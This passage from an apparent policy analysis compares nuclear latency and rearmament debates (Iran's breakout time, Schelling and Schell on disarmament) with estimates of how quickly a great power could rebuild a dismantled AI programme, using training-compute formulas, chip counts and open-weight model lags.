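Assessments of the damage conflicted. A leaked early Defense Department intelligence report suggested that the strikes had set Iran back only a few months (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, *Defense Department intelligence report*, 2025), while the White House maintained that they had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reported that in September the Institute for Science and International Security counted nearly 22,000 centrifuges knocked out at three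 sites and saw "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants. The later American estimate of nine months to a year for a finished bomb implies a delay of about six months, much closer to the leaked report than to the White House's account.

Some of these assessments are compatible, because the Institute was describing particular plants and the intelligence agencies were estimating what the whole country could do. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs with further enrichment, and no outsider has verified where it is now. If the stock is intact and Iran can reach it, three or four surviving cascades could turn it into bomb material, using several hundred of the tens of thousands of centrifuges Iran once had.

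Iran may have kept some centrifuges. Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Iran had gathered centrifuges in the deep tunnels of Pickaxe Mountain. Some American officials saw this as an attempt to protect them from bombing. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* had already identified the complex as a possible site for rebuilding the enrichment programme.

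Israel also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, which makes it harder to estimate how long it would take Iran to build a weapon. David Albright, who runs the Institute, told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". This is MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge, applied to assassination. Albright thinks the killings have made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended.

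The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed Ali Khamenei. This second campaign concentrated on conventional forces and the leadership. After two months of war, American intelligence agencies had not changed their estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. According to the Miami Herald, this suggests that seriously delaying the programme may require removing or destroying Iran's uranium.

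### Iran in late 2026

In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. Within weeks each had violated it and accused the other of doing so. By 1 December Trump was no longer seeking an agreement, and Iranian officials said they had plans to break the American naval blockade of their ports, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026).

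Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed nuclear sites since June 2025, and in the quarter before the IAEA's November board meeting they inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. In a statement quoted in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), the United States and three European governments complained that the agency had been unable to track the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month. The agency does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

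Officials from both countries have said this year that Iran has not resumed enrichment. Its foreign minister said in March that the uranium was under rubble and that there was "no plan" to recover it. But American views of Iran's intentions have become more pessimistic. In July, Ynet relayed a New York Times report that American intelligence believed the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, wanted a warhead that could fit on a long-range missile. Much of that intelligence dated from before the war, and Khamenei had not appeared in public since an Israeli strike wounded him in February.

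Before June 2025, Iran had a very short breakout time, but inspectors could see most of its nuclear material. It now probably needs longer to build a bomb, and outsiders know much less about its programme.

### Research on other latent states

Iran is a single case, and few states have such determined enemies. Political scientists have also looked for patterns among all states able to make bomb material, but early on they had difficulty deciding which states those were. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, criticised even sophisticated studies for using misleading measures, and argued that journalists, diplomats and scholars had exaggerated how many countries could build a bomb quickly.

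The dataset in *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) covers plants for enriching uranium or for reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel) between 1939 and 2012. The published version, Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, lists 253 plants, with the dates when each was built and operated and whether it had foreign help, a military purpose or a possibly secret origin. The data put 31 countries in the latent category at some point. *Atomic Ambiguity* compares this with the 13 countries that have ever had nuclear weapons, presumably including the three former Soviet republics that inherited theirs. If about ten countries built their own, roughly two-thirds of latent states did not build a bomb.

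Earlier statistical work had suggested that having such plants brought some deterrent benefit. In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark tested this with a different research design, comparing measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes. They found no significant relationship between latency and being the target of a military dispute. However, latent states were more likely to face American sanctions and to start military disputes themselves. Mehta and Whitlark concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They also expected that latency would do Iran more harm than good after the 2015 deal. Events over the following decade matched that expectation, although Iran is a single case and the deal collapsed for reasons outside their data.

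In *Atomic Leverage* (2017), Volpe studied a different benefit, winning concessions by threatening to build a bomb. Using case studies, he argued that the threat works best at an intermediate level of capability. A state with too little capability cannot make the threat believable, while one that almost has the bomb will struggle to convince anyone that it would stop in return for a concession. Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) extends the argument to seven decades of cases, in which some states won concessions from superpowers this way and many others failed.

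Matthew Fuhrmann's book *Influence without Arms* is more favourable to latency. Its chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* sets out three ways a state without nuclear weapons might deter an attack. It could threaten to build a bomb in response, build one during the war and retaliate later, or leave the attacker unsure whether it already had one. The book combines statistics with case studies and concludes that latency can deter and bring influence, but can also provoke conflict and arms races.

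These results conflict partly because the studies address different questions. The same enrichment plant might bring a state both bargaining power and sanctions. The studies also draw on the same 31 or so countries, so reclassifying a few plants or disputes can change the result. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) wrote that "very little is actually known about" latency.

### Why a coming shift in power can lead to war

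Models of preventive war begin with a state that is about to become much stronger. It could promise its rival not to exploit its new strength, but nothing would make it keep that promise once it was stronger. The rival may then prefer to fight now, while it still has the advantage, even though both would be better off with a lasting bargain.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), added that a state usually chooses to bring about such a shift by investing in weapons. If its rival can see that investment, the threat of attack should deter the state from making it, and there is neither a war nor a weapons programme. If the rival can't see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence.

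A simplified version of the rival's choice shows how this works. Attacking looks worthwhile when

q × s × L > C

where q is the probability that the other side is secretly building the weapon, s the chance that an attack would stop it, L the loss if it succeeded, and C the cost of attacking. Suppose that L is 100 and C is 20. If an attack has a 50% chance of working, the rival needs to be more than 40% sure that there is a secret programme. If an attack is certain to work, 20% is enough. Better weapons for preventive war therefore lower the standard of proof, and more of the states attacked will turn out to have been building nothing. Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

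In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe modelled a nuclear programme that advances over time while a rival gets only imperfect information about its progress. The rival can tolerate the programme as long as success seems distant, but war becomes more likely when it believes success is near. Because its estimate may be wrong, the rival may attack a programme that is years from a bomb, or wait too long to attack one that is almost finished.

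Breakout time limits how long a government can wait for better information. If breakout time is short and there are no inspectors, the government has to act on suspicion or live with the risk. A short breakout time and poor information therefore each make the other more dangerous, and losing inspectors can be as dangerous as losing several months of warning.

Iran's recent history fits parts of this theory. The first war came when its breakout time was at its shortest. When the second began, American agencies thought Iran would need at least nine months to finish a bomb, longer than before the first. But by then the inspectors had gone, and the first campaign had shown that an attack could work and that the attackers could bear the consequences. Both wars had other causes, including Iran's missiles and regional allies, so they are not a clean test of the theory.

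It has also become hard to get inspectors back into Iran. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran will not discuss resuming inspections while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites. Iran has also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and wants assurances that nobody will misuse what the inspectors learn. Its fear is reasonable, since a list of surviving sites would help an attacker choose targets. But without inspections the IAEA cannot ease the suspicions that make an attack more likely.

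Similar reasoning applies to conventional weapons. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to present Katz with Iran assessment* (2026) reported on 4 December that Israel's political leaders wanted to consider military action before Iran could rebuild its missile stocks and air defences. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that fear of a rival nearing a decisive AI capability could prompt a preventive attack, even if the capability is a fantasy.

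### Do short breakout times cause wars?

No statistical study directly tests how breakout time affects the risk of attack. A yes-or-no measure of latency treats a small pilot plant much like an industrial one, and almost no country except Iran has public breakout estimates in weeks or months. The evidence therefore comes from a few cases, which conflict. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 before either had started operating, when a bomb was still years away. It attacked Iran in 2025, when Iran could have produced enough material for a bomb in less than a week. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme. Japan has been close to a bomb for decades without provoking an attack.

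The states that were attacked all had much stronger enemies that assumed the worst about their intentions and expected an attack to succeed. A short breakout time probably increases the risk of attack in those conditions, but there are too few cases to estimate by how much.

Selection effects further weaken the evidence. Governments are more likely to seek latency if they already feel threatened, so latent states might have more disputes even if their plants made no difference. The United States is more likely to impose sanctions on states it already distrusts. A government that expected to be bombed may have given up its programme early or never started one, in which case the data would contain little evidence that the threat of attack deterred it.

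The nuclear record is a limited guide to a reconstitution race, mainly because most latent states faced rivals that already had nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. Two rivals have rarely both been close to a bomb while neither openly had one. Argentina and Brazil were in that position in the 1980s. They opened their plants to each other and set up a joint inspection agency in 1991. India and Pakistan could both assemble weapons by about 1990 but held back from testing them until May 1998, when India tested and Pakistan followed less than three weeks later. None of these four countries had first dismantled an arsenal, and neither pair had just seen the failure of a system that both sides depended on.

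The United States and Israel already had nuclear weapons, so they could respond to Iran's progress only by bargaining, threats, sabotage or attack. Two powers that had dismantled their AI programmes could also respond to each other by rebuilding. If they still had their nuclear arsenals, attacking each other would be far more dangerous than attacking Iran was, and rebuilding would seem to have few drawbacks by comparison. C in the inequality above would therefore be much lower, and a government would start rebuilding on much weaker evidence against its rival.

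## How long an AI rebuild would take

Nobody has published an estimate of how long a great power would need to rebuild an AI programme it had dismantled. Barnett and Scher's list of open questions includes how long it takes to build an AI data centre and how long it takes to reach a given level of capability. Only one stage of an AI rebuild, the training run, has a counterpart to the uranium calculation. For the other stages, the best guide is how fast companies have done similar work.

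### What counts as rebuilt

A government that only wanted its old national system back would have a fixed target, the model as it was when technicians erased it. Matching the shared successor AI would be harder, because researchers from both powers worked on it and it may have improved throughout the settlement. The successor also runs on far more chips than either power could have hidden, so even an equally capable national model would get much less work done.

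Whether a lead is decisive depends on what the rival has. An old model might give a country a decisive lead over one with no advanced AI, but not over one that had restored its own model a week earlier. A lead could also grow quickly if AI does the research. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) calculates that if the current acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year.

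The date of the settlement would affect how soon that could happen. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without its AIs. If the powers dismantled their programmes after that point, a restored model could resume the research largely by itself, and its owner might be well on the way to a decisive lead.

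### Restoring saved weights

A government that had kept its weights would have to retrieve the drive, check that the file was intact, get enough chips running, load the model and test it. Loading a two-terabyte model would take just over an hour from an ordinary solid-state drive, which reads about half a gigabyte per second.

Getting the chips running could take days or months. If they were already in a data centre running something else, engineers would mainly have to change the software. Chips from a warehouse would need racks, cables, cooling and a power supply. In the fastest well-known example, Elon Musk's company xAI said in 2024 that it had assembled a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days, inside a disused factory in Memphis. A few thousand chips should take less time, because many existing data centres have enough power for them.

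A frightened government could also save time by testing less, especially if it did not know how carefully its rival was testing.

### Retraining from retained methods

A state that had deleted its weights but kept its code, data and staff would have to train the model again. The length of the main training run follows from a simple formula:

time = training operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

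An operation is a single addition or multiplication. An H100 can do about 10^15 of them per second at the precision commonly used for training. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice, which is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data.

Training a model that needs 10^27 operations would take about 58 days on 500,000 chips, if each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% utilisation. With 5,000 of the same chips, it would take about 16 years.

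Most published training-compute figures for real models are for open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The leading American companies do not disclose the figures for their best models, but outside estimates put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25. If training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year since then, the largest runs of late 2026 would be close to 10^28.

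| Training run | Operations | On 500,000 chips | On 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 6 hours | 23 days |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| Worked example | 10^27 | 58 days | 16 years |
| Extrapolated frontier, late 2026 | 10^28 | 19 months | 160 years |

The shortest times are unrealistic because each step of training needs the result of the one before, so beyond some point extra chips stop helping. The 5,000-chip column is more informative. A state with that many chips could reproduce a good open model from 2025 in a month, but could not reproduce a 2026 frontier model by the same methods in any useful time. To finish a run of 10^27 operations in six months, it would need about 160,000 chips. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that inspectors would miss 1.5% of today's chips worldwide, which is about twice that number.

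The formula also treats the chips as one machine. Chips hidden at ten separate sites would have to exchange data over long distances, which would lower their utilisation. Moving them to one site would make them easier to find.

Besides the main training run, a laboratory tests its methods on small models beforehand and trains the large model further afterwards to reason, use tools and follow instructions. A state that had kept complete records could skip most of the early experiments. Public models would not fill any gaps in its records. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, suggests that companies with closed models could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, but a secret national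 programme would have few users to learn from.

### Making new chips

A state with too few chips would have to make more. If it still had a factory making chips for the shared AI, it could go back to making an old design. An advanced chip takes about three months to pass through the factory, and workers then have to package it with its memory.

After that delay, production could be very fast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Most existing capacity is therefore recent, and factories working at today's rate could replace all of it in a little over a year. They could make the equivalent of 500,000 H100s in less than two weeks. If the factories stayed open, destroying every AI chip would delay a rebuild by only several months.

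That calculation assumes that the whole world's industry is available, but neither superpower controls all of it. Since 2022, 72% of new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues, but most of the American share came from factories in Taiwan. In a crisis, each government could count only on the factories and suppliers that would still work for it.

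Building a new chip factory takes years even with help. TSMC, which had decades of experience and could buy machines from every major supplier, started construction of its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. A country that also had to develop its own lithography machines would take much longer.

### Which stage sets the total

Some of this work can happen at the same time. While engineers install chips, managers can recall former staff and recover the code and data. The main training run has to wait for both, and the further training and tests come after it. So:

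total = the longer of (getting chips ready, getting staff and data ready) + main run + further training and tests

The table applies this to a model that needs 10^27 operations. The main-run times come from the formula. The other times are rough assumptions, guided where possible by the xAI and TSMC examples.

| Starting point | Chips ready | Staff and data ready | Main run | Further training and tests | Total |
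|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved weights, 10,000 stored chips | 2 months | 1 month | None | 1 month | 3 months |
| No weights, 500,000 stored chips | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months | 2 months | 10 months |
| No weights, 5,000 stored chips | 2 months | 3 months | 16 years | 2 months | Over 16 years |
| No weights or chips, working factory | 10 months | 3 months | 2 months | 2 months | 14 months |
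| No weights, chips or factory | 50 months | 3 months | 2 months | 2 months | 4.5 years |

Chips are the slowest part in every row, because the state either has to install or make them or has too few to finish the run. Recalling researchers faster would save time only in the third row, where it could save a month out of 16 years.

A government that could take over the chips running the shared AI would avoid most of this delay, because the chips would be ready almost at once. It could restore saved weights in about two months or, with 500,000 chips, retrain in about seven. The slowest preparatory step would then be recalling staff and recovering data. A state could also combine the methods by restoring an old model on a few chips in the first weeks and using it to prepare the larger training run.

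### Better algorithms

Better algorithms would shorten the main run. A common estimate in 2025 was that algorithmic progress cut the operations needed by a factor of three each year. At that rate, four years of progress would reduce the 16-year run on 5,000 chips to 71 days.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that progress has sped up. Lifland and colleagues report that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was given unusual access to Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If algorithms improved at twice the old threefold pace, the reduction would be ninefold a year (3 × 3), and the 16-year run would fall to 71 days after two years. The plausible range corresponds to reductions of between 4 and 27 times a year. This conversion is crude because METR's estimate covers progress of all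 kinds, including gains from more compute. METR also discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

A state with few chips might do better to wait before starting a training run that would take 16 years. If it first spent 2.6 years on research while algorithms improved threefold a year, the run would take only 11 months, and it would finish after three and a half years in total. But it probably couldn't keep up that rate of improvement alone with so few chips for experiments, and some new methods only work well at large scale.

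Breakout time would therefore depend as much on how much a settlement slowed research as on how many chips it removed. MIRI's draft treaty restricts both research and chips. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored sites. A run of 10^24 operations on 16 H100s would take about five years with today's methods. Scher and colleagues expect models trained with 10^24 operations to become more capable, possibly much more capable, as methods improve.

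### Open-weight models as a guide

Developers of open-weight models regularly match systems whose makers keep their methods secret. The time they take gives a rough idea of how fast one group can reproduce another's results.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long several open-weight models lagged behind closed ones. For each model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, nobody had released a better open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. At release, DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, had been 175 days behind.

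How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index. Mozilla, which compared the length of tasks that models can complete, found about 4.4 months. For cybersecurity, Barry estimates six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In the scores behind that estimate, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) give in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 in October, between closed models from March (157) and April (162). They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found lags of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The larger gap is probably more accurate, because developers may have trained on the public questions or tuned their models to them.

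None of these figures measures breakout time, because an open model that comes out three months after its closed rival was usually well under way before the rival appeared. Its makers already had staff, chips, data and an earlier version to build on, whereas a dismantled programme would have to reassemble these first. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the followers were further behind than they seemed.

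Followers can also learn by studying the leader's product and training their own models on its answers. After a settlement, the only frontier system they could study would be the shared AI. A state could secretly collect the shared AI's answers for years and use them to train a national model, but that model might learn the faults that had caused the scare.

In one respect, the lag could overstate how long a rebuild would take. A state retraining its own model would already know which methods had worked, while the makers of an open model often have to work them out.

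The lag is more useful for estimating what a state could have without retraining anything. People all over the world have copies of open-weight models, and two governments could not delete them all. A state that honestly erased its own model could still download one of these and run it on a small cluster. If the powers had signed in December 2026, that model would be three to seven months behind the best public systems of that date. It could still be dangerous. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

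### The "dry tinder" argument

The researcher Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that a pause could make a later race much faster, because chips and algorithms would accumulate during the pause. He compares them to dry wood stacked inside a city with a fire outside its gates.

Davidson's target is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project presents in its scenario *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Software progress pauses in about 2030, but the world keeps building chips, partly because large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller, more efficient ones that do not. Davidson reads the scenario as implying that total compute rises about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

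If the deal then collapsed, someone could use all that compute to start an intelligence explosion (also called recursive self-improvement, or RSI), in which AIs build better AIs that do the next round of research faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise in compute would make this process about five times as fast. A hundredfold rise would therefore make it about 25 times as fast (5 × 5), so a year's progress would take about two weeks. After a second hundredfold rise, it would be about 600 times as fast, and a year's progress would take less than a day.

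Algorithms would accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies may study new methods but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A state that broke the deal could adopt all the banned methods at once. Over time, more countries and companies would also have enough compute to try. Davidson thinks each would be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

Davidson concedes that his argument depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. Someone who thinks that an ordinary intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone has little to lose from a faster one. The argument matters more to someone who thinks the risk is about 10%. Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, which starts by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, governments could add chips later, which would be easier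 than persuading them to destroy chips they already had. He is not certain that this would be safer, because software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

How far the argument applies to a dismantled programme depends on what happened to the chips. If the powers shredded most of them under the settlement, little compute would be left for a rebuild. If they instead moved the chips into data centres for the shared AI and kept building more, each power could have far more compute on its own soil than its old national programme had.

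### Testing the fivefold assumption

Davidson's 25-fold figure depends on an estimate that nobody can test directly. One check is to compare it with a model of how compute and labour contribute to AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this one, which he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

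Labour means the work of human or AI researchers, and research compute means the chips that run their experiments. If a hundredfold increase in chips went only into experiments, progress would be about 8 times as fast. If AIs did all the research, more chips would also mean more researchers. A hundredfold increase in both would make progress 100 times as fast, if each additional AI were as useful as the last. The formula produces the figure of 25 if a hundred times as many AI researchers get only eight times as much done, which could happen if they duplicated one another's work. The estimate is therefore plausible, though the exponents are uncertain.

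Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of compute is holding back AI progress now. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that one of METR's main conclusions was that it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Tadepalli replies that Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more research compute as its AIs became more useful, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half.

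If Tadepalli is right that an intelligence explosion is less likely with a fixed number of chips, that could strengthen Davidson's argument. A shortage of compute may be what prevents an explosion today. If so, a pause during which compute grew a hundredfold could remove that obstacle, and the collapse of the pause would then cause an explosion that might never have happened otherwise.

Bottlenecks that chips can't relieve are a better reason to doubt the 25-fold figure. The model in *AI Takeoff*, by the LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026), assumes that AIs will be slow to learn to judge whether a promising result will matter in real use, because such judgement is hard to measure and train. In the model, AIs outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks by June 2027 if this judgement improves as fast as other research skills, and by February 2029 if it improves at the slower rate ronbodkin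 thinks likely. A state with a hundred times as many chips would still have to wait for evidence from real use, so its research would probably speed up by much less than 25 times.

The fivefold rule also applies when a state loses chips. If a state restored its old model on 1% of its former chips, it would go through an intelligence explosion 25 times more slowly, so one that would have taken a year would take 25 years. The state could have its old system back within months and still be decades from a decisive lead, unless it found better algorithms or took more chips.

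## The nuclear argument over whether readiness to rebuild keeps the peace

If two disarmed powers could each rebuild within months, they might race for fear of finishing second. Or neither might start, because a power that cheated would know its rival could soon catch up. Nuclear strategists have argued over these possibilities since 1946. The economist Thomas Schelling expected that readiness to rebuild would make every crisis dangerous, while the journalist Jonathan Schell thought it could keep a disarmed world at peace.

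### Schelling: whoever rebuilds first can stop the others

Schelling wrote a study of the stability of total disarmament in 1961 and an article, *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament*, in 1962. He returned to the subject after Henry Kissinger and three other American elder statesmen called for the abolition of nuclear weapons. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, complained that almost nobody was asking why such a world should be safer than one with some nuclear weapons in it. His argument that it might be more dangerous has four steps:

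1. Disarmed states would still be able to build nuclear weapons.
2. Each would prepare to do so, and would assume that the others were preparing too.
3. When war seemed likely, each would therefore start to rebuild.
4. Whoever finished first could use its weapons, or threaten to use them, to stop the others from finishing.

Schelling thought it misleading to ask whether a country "has the bomb". In 1976, when people were asking this about India, he compared it to asking whether Switzerland has an army. He answered that it doesn't really, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. He thought the better question was how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two, while India, having built some already, might need a few weeks or less. No country had nuclear weapons when the Second World War began in 1939, but two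 were used before it ended.

Preparation would include hiding material. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of Schelling's refrigerator, and water at the bottom of a well would hide it from radiation detectors. Only a whistle-blower would seriously threaten the secret. Schelling expected "responsible" governments to hide material because each would have to assume that the others were doing the same. On this view, governments would hide stocks even if nobody planned an attack.

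The winner of the race could bomb the sites where its enemy was rebuilding and demand surrender while its own stockpile grew. It could also demand that the enemy admit teams to find and wreck its programme, or try to kill the enemy's leaders. Schelling remarked that all of these would count as self-defence. He expected "a nervous world" in which a dozen or so countries would keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans", with practice drills and lists of foreign targets.

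In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, Ford (2010) recounts the strategist Herman Kahn's 1960 argument that an arms agreement could survive violations only if they were small compared with the forces each side was allowed to keep. Ten hidden weapons would add only 1% to a cheat's arsenal if each country had 1,000, but would give it a monopoly if both had otherwise disarmed. Kahn feared that a country with such a lead would attack, convinced that it was performing "a great public service" by ending the arms race.

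Sceptics of disarmament often compare this danger to the summer of 1914. Germany's war plan depended on winning early victories before Russia finished its slow mobilisation, so once Russia began to mobilise, Germany thought it could not wait. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* (1966) reproduced on the blog Isegoria, Schelling imagines that the great powers had been islands, each separated from its worst enemy by a hundred miles of rough water. The technology of 1914 would then have favoured the country being invaded, which could have sunk troop ships at sea and fought the survivors on the beaches, so an attacker would have gained much less by mobilising a week early. Mobilisation was so dangerous in 1914 because an army could achieve so much with a few days' lead.

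Schelling did see ways a disarmed world might remain stable. Former nuclear powers could deter one another from rearming by making it known that they would promptly rearm if any other did. If a race began anyway, they "might, just might" agree to rearm together, each building a small arsenal supervised by the inspectors who had been verifying disarmament.

### Schell: a cheat would gain nothing

The idea that rivals' ability to rebuild could deter cheating is older than Schelling's objections to it. Ford traces it to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, the American government's first serious plan for controlling atomic energy. The report proposed that an international authority own the world's dangerous nuclear plants. But each plant would have to be in some country, and the authority could not defend it against that country's army. The report therefore recommended spreading the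 plants among the major powers. If one government seized those on its soil, others could seize theirs, "so that the act of seizure need not place them at a disadvantage". The proposal became the Baruch Plan, which failed at the United Nations.

The 1946 report is the nuclear proposal closest to a shared successor AI running in data centres on both powers' territory. It was also meant to correct an imbalance that an AI settlement could easily repeat. All the plants that had made the first bombs were in the United States, which gave every country that feared the Americans a reason to build its own in secret. A settlement that left most of the shared AI's chips in one country would give the other a similar reason to hide some.

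Schell developed the idea furthest, in his book *The Abolition* (1984). He wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons without first creating a world government, and saw no sign that anyone wanted one. He agreed with Schelling that nobody could erase the knowledge of how to build the weapons, but thought this made abolition possible. If a country broke the ban, the nations it threatened would build weapons too, and the world would soon return to something like the old balance of terror. The cheat would have paid for an arsenal and wrecked a treaty without gaining an advantage. A country that foresaw this would not start. Schell called this "weaponless deterrence", in which "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation".

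Under Schell's treaty, the former nuclear powers would keep not only their knowledge of how to build weapons but also nuclear material, factories and trained workers at an agreed level of readiness. Perkovich and Acton (2009), in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, give a matter of weeks as an example of how long rearming would take under this proposal. Countries could also build defences against missiles and aircraft and test them openly for years, which a cheat could not do with its small secret force. Schell had also considered the attack that worried Schelling, and insisted that no first strike should be able to destroy a country's capacity to rebuild.

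Much of the disagreement is about how long a cheat would be the only country with the weapon, and what it could do in that time. If nobody interferes with anyone else's work:

length of monopoly = rival's delay in noticing + rival's rebuild time − cheat's rebuild time

Suppose one country secretly starts to rebuild and its rival notices after one month. If both need three months to rebuild, the cheat has a monopoly for one month. If the rival needs five months, the monopoly lasts for three. Schell's system works if the monopoly is too short to be useful. Schelling feared that even a short one would be enough, because the cheat could use it to attack the rival's factories, and the rival might then never finish.

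### What Schell's system would need

Ford's paper examines whether a real country could meet Schell's conditions. Ford had been the American envoy on nuclear nonproliferation and was not hostile to the idea. In 2007, speaking for the US government, he had told a conference that the ability to rebuild would have to be part of deterring anyone from breaking a ban.

Ford distinguishes between two kinds of rebuilding capacity. A government has "Tier One" capacity when it deliberately keeps factories, parts and staff ready so that it can rearm. "Tier Two" capacity is an incidental by-product of having nuclear power stations and a modern scientific establishment. Incidental capacity can also influence other governments. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the American secretary of state hurried to Tokyo to reassure Japan about the alliance. He thinks Washington was especially eager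 to do this because Japan could have built its own bomb.

In AI, deliberate capacity would be something such as a guarded warehouse of chips or a list of engineers to recall, while incidental capacity would be something such as commercial data centres or university computer science departments. Schell's system depends on deliberate capacity, because a threat to rebuild is more convincing if everyone knows the country has practised. Schelling's argument applies to both kinds, so two powers could ban deliberate preparations and still have the problem he described.

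The defence analyst Michael Mazarr, who favoured a version of Schell's system, thought that differences between countries' rebuild times were perhaps its most serious problem. Ford takes an example from a paper by James Acton and two colleagues. Russia continually remanufactures its warheads, while the United States built its warheads once and maintains them, so Russia could probably make many more plutonium cores each year. A treaty could try to make countries equally slow, but negotiators would have to compare secret weapon designs, factories, military procedures and even environmental laws. Meanwhile, each government would have a reason to prepare to rebuild faster than the others. Ford calls this competition a "racing race".

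Countries may not know how long they would take to rebuild. The United States had trouble restarting production even though it still had thousands of nuclear weapons and several well-funded laboratories. In 1989 it closed Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made its plutonium cores, and later found that it needed more cores for one type of warhead. Los Alamos National Laboratory delivered its first new core in 2003, but the core did not pass its quality review until 2007. The weapons laboratories had similar trouble with a classified material known as Fogbank. When they set out to refurbish an older warhead, few records of the manufacturing process survived and almost everyone who had known it was gone. They produced acceptable Fogbank in 2008, reportedly without knowing at first what had fixed the problem.

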